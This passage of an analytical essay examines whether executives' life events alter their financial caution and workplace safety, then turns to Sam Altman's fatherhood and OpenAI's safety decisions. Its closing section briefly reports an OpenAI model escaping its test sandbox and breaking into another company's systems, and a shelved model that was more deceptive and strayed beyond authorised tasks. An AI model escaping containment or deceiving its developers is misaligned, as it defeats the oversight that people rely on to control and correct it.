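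A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.25%, which requires a t-statistic above about 3 or below about −3. The fall in acquisitions in the year after a parent's death (−2.24) and the fall in capital spending (−2.14) do not meet it. The fall in fund managers' tracking error (−2.88) and the rise in women's relative earnings after the birth of a Danish manager's first daughter (2.9) come close but also miss it. This correction is too strict for a study that set out to test one idea, but something close to it is appropriate when someone has picked the results out of a whole literature because they looked interesting.

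Agreement between separate samples is better protection against chance findings. If bereavement had no effect and researchers tested five independent measures of risk in each of two separate groups of bereaved people, the chance of at least one significant fall in a given group would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The chance of at least one in both groups would be about 1.4%. Bereaved chief executives and bereaved fund managers both became more cautious by several measures, so luck is much less likely to explain both results than either one alone.

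The problem is worse if journals prefer positive findings. In a hypothetical case, researchers test 100 ideas, 10 of which are true, with samples large enough to detect a true effect half the time. At the 5% threshold, they will get about 5 true positives, and about 4.5 false ones from the other 90 ideas. If journals publish only the positive results, nearly half of the published findings are wrong. The null results on daughters and politics look like what later researchers would find when checking such a literature.

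Small samples also exaggerate even real effects. If the true effect is one standard error, an estimate must be about twice the true effect to count as significant. The research on executives' divorces used 80 cases and the research on serious illness in executives and their families used 60, so their published effects are probably too large.

### How much of a company's performance the chief executive explains

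Even a real change in an executive may matter little if the company would have done much the same under anyone. Management researchers have tried for half a century to measure the "CEO effect", the share of variation in company performance associated with who is in charge. They usually take return on assets for many companies over many years and remove, in turn, the variation explained by the year, the industry and the company's own average. The remaining variation that coincides with an executive's tenure counts as the CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put most estimates near 15%.

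Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that this method attributes the effects of luck to executives. He replaced every company's real profits with random numbers and left the rest of the data unchanged. The random numbers produced a CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for real profits. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could be distinguished from chance.

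The size of the false effect follows from simple counting. Quigley and Graffin rebuilt the sample with slightly different rules, which gave them 20,348 yearly observations of 1,399 companies under 3,627 chief executives. Giving every executive a separate average adds 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 terms to the equation. Each extra term fits, on average, one part in 20,347 of purely random variation, so together they fit

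2,228 / 20,347 = 11.0%,

which is exactly what Quigley and Graffin got when they used random numbers.

They argue that Fitza was wrong to subtract one figure from the other. Company and industry averages account for much of the variation in real profits, which leaves less noise for the extra terms to fit. The adjusted R², which allows for this, cuts the CEO effect from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data and from 11.0% to zero in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, which is designed for data in which years are grouped by executive, executives by company and companies by industry. It put the CEO effect at 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random ones.

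Quigley and Graffin are right about the subtraction. But Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method one uses. His original random numbers were independent from year to year, but real luck often carries over from one year to the next. If an oil company's chief executive happens to serve during four years of high prices, the company will look well run. Removing the average for each year and the average for the oil industry does not remove a boom that only oil companies enjoyed. Neither the adjusted R² nor a multilevel model can reliably separate lasting luck from skill, since the two both coincide with the executive's time in office.

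The answer lies somewhere between almost nothing and about a fifth, and more studies of this kind are unlikely to narrow that range. The evidence from sudden deaths is more informative because chance decided when the executive's term ended. That evidence makes an answer of almost nothing hard to accept.

A small share of the variation can also be worth a lot of money. In Quigley and Graffin's sample, return on assets has a standard deviation of 7.64 percentage points. If executives account for 13% of the variance, then an executive one standard deviation better than average adds √0.13 × 7.64, or about 2.8 points. Even at Fitza's 3.9%, such an executive adds 1.5 points, compared with an average return of 4.6%. A chief executive who has little effect on profit may also still have a large effect on risk, because a gamble that pays nothing on average makes results more uncertain.

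In *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019) examined 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 of their senior colleagues and found that the colleagues also affected performance, though less than the chief executives did. Those colleagues may offset some of the effect of a chief executive's grief or distraction.

### When the chief executive is in hospital

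A hospital stay takes an executive away from work for a while without a change of chief executive. Bennedsen and colleagues linked the national patient registry to the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company under the same chief executive in years with and without a hospital stay. The board's reasons for choosing that person were the same in both sets of years, so endogenous matching can't explain the difference.

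A ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profit as a share of assets by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. People usually miss more work than the days they spend in hospital, which helps explain the size of the loss. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

The effect depended on the length of the stay. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), a draft with a smaller sample, reported operating profit of 9.4% of assets in years when the chief executive stayed out of hospital, 9.6% in years with a single day in hospital, 8.3% after stays of five to nine days and 7.7% after stays of ten to nineteen. Stays by other senior managers had no detectable effect in the draft and about half the effect of the chief executive's stays in the published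 article.

Poor company performance might put an executive in hospital, or a thriving company might tempt an executive to leave hospital early. Bennedsen and colleagues dealt with the first possibility by looking only at illnesses that doctors do not link to stress. For the second, they predicted the length of each stay from how often the same condition leads to a long stay nationally, which does not depend on the executive's company. The results held in both cases, and also at companies that kept the same chief executive afterwards.

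This is the best evidence against the claim that who runs a company makes little difference to it, although it comes from fairly small companies, with average sales of about $25 million in the 2012 draft. The effects were also large in family firms and in firms without a board, where one person has more control. A multinational with a strong second-in-command may cope better.

The hospital study gives less support to the idea that an executive's feelings or values matter. A sick executive works less, and nothing in the data points to a new attitude to risk, yet investment fell along with profit. If absence alone can reduce investment, a fall in investment after a bereavement may also reflect absence rather than caution. The study therefore makes it more believable that a death in the family affects the company, but a little less believable that it does so by changing the executive's appetite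 for risk.

### Which life-event findings hold up

The table applies the three objections to the main findings about life events.

| Finding | Did the board choose this kind of person? | Could it be luck? | Could one person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer acquisitions after a parent's death | No, the executive is the same before and after | Possibly, but fund managers also became cautious | Yes |
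| Lower capital spending after a parent's death | No, for the same reason | Quite possibly | Less clear |
| More women hired after a manager's first daughter | No, the manager and workplace are the same | Unlikely for relative earnings, possible for the rest | Yes, in a small workplace |
| Higher CSR ratings where the executive has a daughter | Possibly | Quite possibly | Doubtful |
| Lower share-price risk in the year of a divorce | No, but trouble at work may affect the marriage | Quite possibly | Unclear |
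| Less risk under married executives | Quite possibly | Less of a worry than selection | Unclear |
| More investment under executives with more children | Quite possibly | Less of a worry than selection | Unclear |

Selection does not easily explain the findings on bereavement and on Danish managers, because those studies follow the same person in the same job. It remains a plausible explanation for most of the findings on marriage and family size, and the comparison of state divorce laws only partly rules it out. The finding on CSR ratings is in between, because a board cannot easily select for the sex of an executive's children, but fathers of daughters may choose to work at different companies.

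Chance is the more serious threat to the bereavement findings. The results for fund managers make it a less likely explanation, because their tracking error fell after a bereavement, and fell further at funds run by one person than at funds run by a team. But the samples of fund managers and chief executives come from the same researchers, who used the same method to trace the deaths. The records of chief executives' parents end in 2014, so another team could now repeat the tests on a decade of later deaths and specify the outcomes in advance. Chance is a greater worry for the divorce finding, because share-price risk fell without any clear change in the main investment and borrowing decisions, and luck could easily produce such a mixed result.

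A chief executive's mood could most plausibly matter in acquisitions. Cain and McKeon cite research by Graham, Harvey and Puri in which chief executives dominated decisions about mergers and acquisitions more than other corporate decisions. A takeover is a single large choice that one person can decline to make. Capital spending at a big company is the sum of many projects, proposed by other people and possibly started years earlier, so it should respond less, and more slowly, to events in the chief executive's private life. The fall in acquisitions after a parent's death is therefore easier to believe than the fall in capital spending, even though their t-statistics are almost the same.

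## Whether caution with money goes with care about safety

If an executive makes fewer acquisitions after a parent's death, shareholders face less uncertainty, but workers and customers are not necessarily safer. The studies of bereavement, marriage and divorce did not measure safety. Their measures of financial caution also conflict. Researchers interpret lower investment after a bereavement as caution, but they interpret higher investment by executives with many children the same way, because it protects those executives' jobs.

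### Financial risk and safety risk

Financial risk, as these studies measure it, is uncertainty about a company's results. It falls mainly on shareholders and lenders, who accept it in return for an expected profit and can spread their money across many companies. Safety risk is the chance that the company injures or kills someone. It falls on workers, customers and neighbours, who may gain little from taking it and can't spread the risk of injury as investors spread their money.

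Suppose a factory has an old boiler with a 1% chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would cost the company $20 million and other people $80 million. A safer boiler would cost $500,000 for each year of its life. An executive who goes by average outcomes should replace the boiler if

*c* < *p* × (*L* + *wH*),

where *c* is the yearly cost of the new boiler, *p* is the chance of an explosion, *L* is the company's loss and *H* is everyone else's. The weight *w* is how much the executive counts other people's losses, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the company's own). If *w* is 0, the right-hand side is $200,000 and the old boiler stays. If *w* is 1, it is $1 million and the executive replaces the boiler. The decision changes at *w* = 0.375.

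Financial caution, by contrast, makes an executive give the possible $20 million loss more weight than its average cost, which might be enough to justify the new boiler. But the executive could instead insure the company for perhaps $250,000 a year, which would make its results steadier and leave the workers in as much danger as before.

The usual measures could rank these executives in the wrong order. A new boiler adds to capital spending, so the executive who bought one to protect workers would look bolder than the one who put off the purchase.

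There is still reason to expect financial caution and care about safety to go together, because accidents cost companies money. Zhang (2025) reports in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* that workplace injuries and illnesses reduce innovation, productivity and company value. A company with little debt and plenty of cash can also afford repairs in a bad year. How far caution protects other people depends largely on how much of the cost of the harm the company bears. If the company in the example had to pay the full $100 million, even an executive who cared only about profit would replace the boiler.

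### After a fellow director's death

Researchers have come closest to studying financial caution and care about safety together by looking at how chief executives respond to the death of a company director. Such a death has a known date, although it is an event in the chief executive's working life and not at home. In *That could have been me*, Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019) argued that it makes chief executives more aware that they too will die (mortality salience) and leads them to reconsider their priorities.

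The researchers found 755 directors' deaths between 1990 and 2013. Many of the companies lacked full data or a close match, which left 89 that had lost a director and 89 similar ones that had not. They matched the companies on size, profitability, board size and the ages of the chief executive and directors, and followed them for up to four years before and after the death.

Chen and colleagues measured ethical conduct with KLD's CSR ratings, the same source used in the research on executives' daughters. KLD records strengths, such as using renewable energy, and concerns, such as toxic emissions. INSEAD Knowledge describes the score as strengths minus concerns, but according to the published article, the researchers counted only the strengths.

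The average score rose from 0.56 strengths to 1.01 at companies that had lost a director, and from 0.47 to 0.56 at the others. After adjustment for other factors, the estimated effect was 0.37 strengths (t = 3.16), or roughly one extra strength for every three companies. The effect is 57% of the average score, but the average is low because at least half of the yearly scores were zero.

Several details suggest that the chief executive was responsible. The effect was larger by about one strength when the director had joined the board during the chief executive's tenure, and by 0.56 when the death was sudden, though only 12 deaths were sudden. Ratings also rose at other companies where the chief executive sat on the board, which a change at the first company would not explain. But the main estimate is less secure than its t-statistic suggests. When the researchers loosened the matching to include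 223 deaths, the estimate fell to 0.23, with a t-statistic of 1.67.

These ratings are a poor measure of safety. Product safety and quality is one of the six areas in the score, but Chen and colleagues tested it only in combination with employee relations and diversity. They found that those three areas together rose by 0.24 strengths, while community relations, human rights and the environment together rose by only 0.07, which could be chance. The score also counts strengths but not concerns, so a company's score could have risen because it promoted women, even if its factories became more dangerous.

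The companies may also have grown more slowly. INSEAD's *A director's death improves firm's pro-social behaviour* mentions that an early version of the paper found a fall in asset growth, but gives no figure, and the published article does not report growth. The evidence on acquisitions is better. *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness* (Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang, 2017) found that chief executives made fewer acquisitions, especially large ones, after the death of an independent director (one who was not also a manager of the company). The sample was 296 deaths between 2002 and 2012, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

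A director's death seems to be followed by less expansion and somewhat better treatment of employees, but the researchers do not think that caution explains both. Chen and colleagues distinguish death anxiety, which makes people withdraw from work soon after a death, from death reflection, which develops more slowly and makes them want to help others. Shi and colleagues attribute even the fall in acquisitions to reflection. As Rice Business explains, one theory predicted that a reminder of death would make executives pursue wealth and status harder, and another predicted that they would care less about such goals. The fall in acquisitions fits the second theory. If that theory is right, the executives may have been as willing to take risks as before but less interested in the wealth and status that acquisitions could bring.

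Chen and colleagues also suggest that some executives may have spent shareholders' money on good causes for their own satisfaction, whether or not the company benefited. Executives who did this would be generous to employees but not cautious with investors' money.

Evidence from the pandemic hints that caution and concern for others are related. *How CEOs Respond to Mortality Salience During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that chief executives of S&P 500 companies showed more concern for others when daily COVID deaths in the US were higher. The association was stronger among executives with a high "prevention focus", a tendency to concentrate on avoiding losses and meeting obligations. But much else changed along with the number of deaths, and an executive's concern for others doesn't necessarily make a workplace safer.

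### Childhood disasters and company risk

More direct evidence comes from executives who lived through natural disasters as children. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied 1,508 American-born chief executives of S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2012. They built a record of earthquakes, hurricanes, floods, fires and other disasters in every US county since 1900, then calculated the share of the population killed by these disasters in each executive's birth county while the executive was between 5 and 15.

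The researchers counted the tenth of executives whose counties had the highest disaster death rates as severely exposed, and the others whose counties had any disaster deaths in those years as moderately exposed. The table shows how companies run by each group differed from companies whose chief executives had no exposure to fatal disasters.

| Outcome | Average | Moderate exposure (points) | Severe exposure (points) |
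|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of assets | 25.4% | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| Cash as a share of assets | about 11% | −1.2 | +2.2 |
| Chance of announcing an acquisition in a year | 30% | +6.1 | −8.1 |
| Yearly share-price volatility | 35% | +3.7 | −3.6 |

Executives moderately exposed to disasters as children took more risk by every measure, while those severely exposed took less. Companies run by the moderately exposed executives were also more likely to go bankrupt, and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. Bernile and colleagues suggest that a child who lives through a disaster without seeing its worst effects learns that danger is survivable, whereas a child who sees many deaths learns what can go wrong.

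Simply comparing executives with and without disaster experience could hide this pattern, because the two effects would partly cancel out, or could show only the effect of the larger group. The European's *CEOs who endured childhood disasters show greater appetite for risky debt* describes research on more than 2,000 American-born chief executives. Those with early disaster experience seemed to prefer public bonds to bank loans, and the researchers think they wanted to avoid a bank's close supervision. An executive who dislikes supervision by lenders may not welcome safety inspectors either, though nobody has tested this.

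Bernile and colleagues' comparison of executives is stronger than most. They adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the executive's birth year and home state, and how disaster-prone the birth county had been since 1900. They found similar results when they compared executives who had lived through a major disaster with others of about the same age from unaffected counties within 100 miles. They also repeated the analysis 500 times with randomly assigned birth counties, and the pattern almost never appeared.

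The researchers did not know where the executives grew up, so they assumed it was the county of birth. This assumption probably makes the estimates less precise rather than creating a false pattern. The results were stronger among executives who got their Social Security numbers in their home state, usually as teenagers.

A bigger problem is that companies and executives may choose each other partly for their appetite for risk. Bernile and colleagues looked at 41 changes of chief executive in which the company had probably not chosen the timing and the old and new executives had different levels of exposure. Debt rose by about 2 percentage points more when the new executive belonged to a group that takes more risk (t = 1.81). But as the researchers acknowledge, the board still chose the new executive and may have wanted someone bolder.

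### Childhood disasters and workplace injuries

Michel Magnan of Concordia University in Montreal, with Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang, asked whether executives who had lived through disasters also ran safer workplaces. They used a similar method and the same age range, but measured disasters by economic damage instead of deaths. According to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, they studied more than 500 chief executives of S&P 1500 companies between 2002 and 2011 and took injury figures from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

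Companies run by executives from the worst-hit counties had about 24% fewer injuries and illnesses per hour worked than similar companies. The researchers adjusted for company size, industry, financial pressure, union strength and other factors.

The researchers say in *CEOs Who Experience Natural Disasters Are More Likely to Lead Safer Workplaces*, their own summary in Claims Journal, that further tests ruled out risk aversion as the explanation. They think early adversity may have made these executives more empathetic and given them a stronger sense of responsibility for others, which would mean a higher *w* in the boiler example.

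The difference was largest where unions were weak, where the company was under heavy pressure to meet earnings targets, and where the chief executive had more power relative to the board, which supports this interpretation. Protecting workers in a year when the company may miss its target puts profit, and perhaps the executive's bonus or job, at some risk. An executive mainly concerned with avoiding financial trouble would be tempted to protect profit instead. Magnan suggests that powerful chief executives who believe in safety can go ahead even when the board objects to the cost, while weaker ones give way.

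Companies under pressure also have more reason to hide injuries, so a low count could mean underreporting. But these companies invested more in health and safety programmes and eased excessive workloads, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The 24% figure is probably too precise. The researchers counted only the most exposed tenth of executives, which would be about 50 people, as having had a traumatic childhood experience, so the estimate may be exaggerated. The comparison group presumably includes moderately exposed executives. If they are as bold about safety as Bernile and colleagues found them to be about debt, part of the gap could come from extra injuries at their companies. Comparing executives with severe, moderate and no exposure would show whether it does.

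Researchers can test whether financially cautious policies account for the lower injury rate, but this doesn't fully test the role of risk aversion, because an executive might be cautious in ways that those policies don't reveal.

The executives with the safest workplaces are probably also financially cautious. Magnan and colleagues' worst-hit group probably overlaps heavily with the severely exposed group in Bernile and colleagues' study. Both studies draw on S&P 1500 companies and single out the most exposed tenth. Bernile and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between an executive's exposure to disaster deaths and to economic damage, and they found similar financial results when they classified executives by damage. So the same childhood experience seems to go with less debt, fewer acquisitions and fewer injuries. A disaster could have made a child both warier of losses and more concerned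 for other people, so the financial caution didn't necessarily prevent the injuries.

A childhood disaster is part of an executive's background before they take office, so researchers can't compare the same executive's company before and after it. They also can't infer much from the effect of a flood at age nine about how a 55-year-old will respond to a death or a birth, because many attitudes form in childhood and a disaster affects a whole community in a way that losing an elderly parent does not. These studies can help show whether caution with money and care about safety tend to occur in the same people, but they can't show that an event in adult life would change either one.

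### How a chief executive affects injury rates

A chief executive can stop an acquisition alone but usually needs other people's help to prevent an injury. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, summarise *Safety in the C-Suite*, a study Tucker co-wrote on how chief executives influence safety. It drew on 2,714 employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organisations, which had between 15 and 3,085 employees each. More than 40% of the organisations were in the public sector, so they differ a good deal from the large listed companies in most research on executives.

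The study found that chief executives affect injuries indirectly:

1. The chief executive gives safety priority, for instance by paying for maintenance and training and by giving safety staff the power to do their jobs.
2. The senior managers who work closely with the chief executive begin to give it priority too.
3. Lower-level managers and supervisors learn from how the senior managers behave.
4. Frontline employees have fewer injuries.

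A change in a chief executive's priorities can weaken at each level of management. If each level passed on half of the change, an eighth would remain after three levels. The real proportions are unknown, but an effect on injuries should be slower and harder to detect than an effect on acquisitions. Influence could also run the other way, because a good safety record may lead managers to see their chief executive as committed to safety.

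Many of the practices that Tucker and Germain recommend take up a chief executive's time. They include insisting on regular inspections, listening to workers' ideas and considering safety when setting production schedules. Distraction could therefore reduce financial risk but make workplaces less safe, because an executive too distracted to pursue takeovers may also stop asking about inspections. Zhang similarly found that when shareholders were distracted by other matters, companies invested less in safety, gave employees heavier workloads and had more injuries.

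Zhang found fewer injuries at companies whose top management included a general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. A general counsel may help keep safety standards steady when a chief executive's priorities change.

### Is a cautious investor also a careful guardian of safety?

Some executives are both cautious with money and careful about safety, but financial caution is weak evidence of care about safety. The best evidence that the two go together is the overlap between the severely exposed executives in the two disaster studies. Magnan and colleagues also note that earlier research often linked overconfidence and share-based pay to worse safety. Overconfident executives may underestimate the risk of accidents as well as business losses, so an event that made them less confident could improve both kinds of decision.

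The difference in injuries was largest where safety was most likely to conflict with short-term profit, which is the best evidence against treating caution with money and care about safety as one trait. A financially cautious executive has a reason to prevent accidents that would cost the company a lot, but much less reason to prevent harm that insurers, workers or the public would pay for.

Whether a life event improves safety should therefore depend on how it affects the executive. Greater concern for other people should help even when the company would escape most of the cost of an accident. Anxiety about losses should help mainly when the company would pay. Greater fear of being fired could improve or worsen safety, since a serious accident or a missed profit target can end a career. Distraction would probably make safety worse.

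Researchers could test this with existing data. Liu and colleagues traced parental deaths from 1994 to 2014, and Magnan and colleagues' injury records run from 2002 to 2011. If the 317 deaths were spread evenly over time, about 150 would fall in the years with injury data, though not every company would have usable records. Comparing acquisitions and injuries at the same companies before and after those deaths would show whether bereaved executives who became more careful with money also became more careful about safety.

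## What AI lab leaders have said about family, and what their labs did

Only a handful of companies, the frontier AI labs, train the most capable AI models. That is too few to compare labs whose leaders have just had a child with similar labs whose leaders have not, so the remaining evidence is what leaders have said in public and what their labs decided. There is most evidence of both kinds for Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He became a father in February 2025, and interviewers have since asked him whether this changed how he handles the dangers of AI.

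### Sam Altman on fatherhood

Altman announced the birth on X on 22 February 2025 and wrote that he had "never felt such love" (PinkNews, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman welcomes baby with husband*, 2025). That June, Emily Chang of Bloomberg TV asked him whether parenthood had changed his perspective on building advanced AI. Altman said many people had told him they were happy he was having a child, because they thought he would make better decisions "for humanity as a whole". He added that he had really wanted to get it right before, and still did (Smith, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*, 2025).

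He also told Chang that fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities", without saying what this meant for OpenAI. His later remarks suggest he meant how he spends his time. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine*, quotes him as saying that anything he spends time on now has to beat such a high baseline that "most other things fell away". He had also given up his regular weightlifting and meditation. Such an executive might have less time for safety reviews, or might drop other work and have more time for them.

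Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, returned to the subject in spring 2026. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her*, Altman said people often ask whether he now feels more responsible for not destroying the world with AI. He told Segall that avoiding this is his "highest order bit", a programmer's term for what matters most. But he said his feelings about algorithmic feeds and iPads in small children's hands had changed "hugely". He hoped Segall was not letting her young son use AI yet, and said his own son would not use it for a while.

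So Altman has described a new attitude to children's screen use but not to catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that his attitude to catastrophic risk stayed the same, because he could hardly have answered that fatherhood made him take it more seriously without admitting that he hadn't taken it seriously enough before.

In September 2025, seven months after the birth, OpenAI launched Sora, an app built around an algorithmic feed of AI-generated videos, despite his changed view of feeds. The company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the same week, but a couple had sued it a month earlier over their teenage son's death, and that lawsuit is enough to explain the controls without the birth.

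A parent can care about a child's future without wanting to slow AI down. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* recounts that when Altman's son was a few months old, Altman told the comedian Theo Von that the boy would never be smarter than an AI. He told Segall that he loves the idea of his son growing up in such a world. But Fortune (2025) quoted him in June as saying of children growing up with AI, "I suspect this is not all going to be good."

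Altman used to write letters to his son about problems at work. These may be better evidence than his later interviews, because they would show what he was thinking at the time. Munis reports that he stopped writing them when he realised that opponents in a lawsuit could demand to see them.

Munis reported in February that Altman and his husband were expecting a second child later in 2026, and an updated version of the article still included this in June. A birth in the second half of 2026 would coincide with the most eventful months in OpenAI's history of safety decisions, so its effect on those decisions, if any, would be very hard to isolate.

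### Who can approve or stop a release

Altman's attitude can affect a release only as far as he controls it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, describes the procedure. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which does not include Altman, can delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern.

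Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar arrangement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, made decisions jointly with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of applying the policy. Anthropic's board can replace the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect a majority of that board.

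A board can have the formal power to make a decision but be unable to enforce it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and, according to Smith, raised concerns about his transparency and the company's safety processes. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later alleged that he had given the board inaccurate information about those processes. Employees and investors protested the dismissal, and Altman returned in less than a week. A later investigation concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Directors who tried to stop a release that staff and investors wanted could face the same resistance.

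### OpenAI's safety decisions, 2024 to 2026

The table lists OpenAI's main safety decisions and public positions on either side of the birth in February 2025, with causes other than fatherhood.

| Date | Decision or position | Direction | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Disbanded the Superalignment team | Speed | Its leaders had resigned; pressure to launch products |
| April 2025 | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did | Speed | Competition |
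| December 2025 | Advertised for a head of preparedness | Caution | Stronger models |
| April 2026 | Planned to give a new model only to selected companies | Caution | The model's abilities |
| August 2026 | Paused training and tightened security | Caution | A model's break-in at another company |
| August 2026 | Backed a California safety law | Caution | The same incident; the law also binds rivals |
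| Early September 2026 | Released GPT-6 Astra | Speed | Competition |
| Late September 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Caution | Poor results in safety tests; public alarm |
| October 2026 | Altman accepted "some bad things" but not catastrophic risk | Both | A dispute with Anthropic over regulation |
| November 2026 | Proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Caution | Staff worries; rivals' proposals |

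Before the birth, OpenAI had a Superalignment team, whose job was to keep control of future AI systems much smarter than people. In December 2023 the team published early research on using one language model to oversee another. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the following spring and the company disbanded the team, according to Confino's *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

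In November 2024, three months before he became a father, Altman sounded confident about alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend). In the interview Confino describes, he said it had "worked surprisingly well". By October 2026 he was less reassuring. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he discusses how to sandbox models of superhuman ability (test them in a sealed-off computer system) as an unsolved safety problem. Between those dates he became a father, but one of OpenAI's models also escaped from a sandbox.

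In April 2025, about two months after Altman became a father, OpenAI revised its safety framework for the first time since the birth. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. The revision favoured speed, and the clause is plainly a response to competition.

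In December 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI was offering $550,000 a year for a "head of preparedness" to reduce the dangers of its models, a job Altman warned would be stressful. The salary suggests that the company took the work seriously, although filling a post is a routine decision. In April 2026, Mother Jones cited an Axios report that OpenAI would give its next model only to a select group of companies. A limited release reduces sales, so it is better evidence of caution than a job advertisement. But the decision depended on that model's capabilities, and OpenAI had little reason to restrict its weaker predecessors in the same way.

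In July 2026, 17 months after the birth, Fortune reported that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox during a test. It had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, and come back with an answer. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman calls this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures. He now says OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it.

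Altman himself has therefore named the break-in as a cause of the new caution. The company was also under pressure to explain what had gone wrong. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* includes a debate about whether OpenAI had taken security seriously beforehand.

In August OpenAI backed a California law that requires AI developers to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks and to report any loss of control over a model. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for the law to cover monitoring during development. A company that has just had to take such precautions loses little if its rivals must take them too.

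OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, about six weeks after news of the break-in. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to the era of artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Days later the company reported that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected this so soon.

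The same week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman then said in an interview, described in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop development, and that selling OpenAI's shares to the public would be "ill-timed" before 2027. In February the company had been preparing for a possible sale in the fourth quarter of 2026. Postponing a sale has a financial cost, so it is stronger evidence of caution than a promise to defy investors, but selling during a public scare might also have brought a poor price.

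Amodei published an essay that month asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman backed it the same day and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Rivals can be cautious more easily when they agree, because neither loses customers to the other by waiting. At the end of September, Brockman and other AI executives signed an agreement at the White House to set voluntary standards.

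OpenAI's most concrete act of restraint came in the same weeks. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release, according to Reuters (September 2026) in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A chief executive without children applying the same standards would have had the same reason to hold it back. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026).

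In October the news site Politico asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. In further remarks quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman said he would not give up those benefits to guarantee that there would be no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. He said he would accept "bounded risks" that developers understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

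For ordinary harms, he weighs costs against benefits and expects the benefits to win. For catastrophes, such as a serious loss of control over AI, he sets a limit that no benefit can justify crossing. That limit matches what he told Segall in the spring, so he was not retreating from it in the October interview. But it is hard to tell which risks will stay limited, and OpenAI, for example, presumably thought its sandbox was secure until a model got out.

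Altman was also arguing against a rival's policy. He told Politico that some people consider AI so dangerous that one lab should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied, according to Stanciuc, that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. The dispute over regulation is enough to explain when Altman made his remarks and what he emphasized.

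**Limits on superhuman AI.** On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit in stages. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

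Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their labs' strongest internal models could be released safely ("Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", November 2026). Amodei had been pressing for a slower pace since September. Altman and Brockman had good reasons to act regardless of what had happened at home. Their proposal will not restrain OpenAI unless the labs agree on a limit.

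Altman has not publicly attributed any of these decisions to his son. The evidence that chief executives act differently after having a child concerns pay and hiring, not product safety.

### Dario Amodei and the cost of delay

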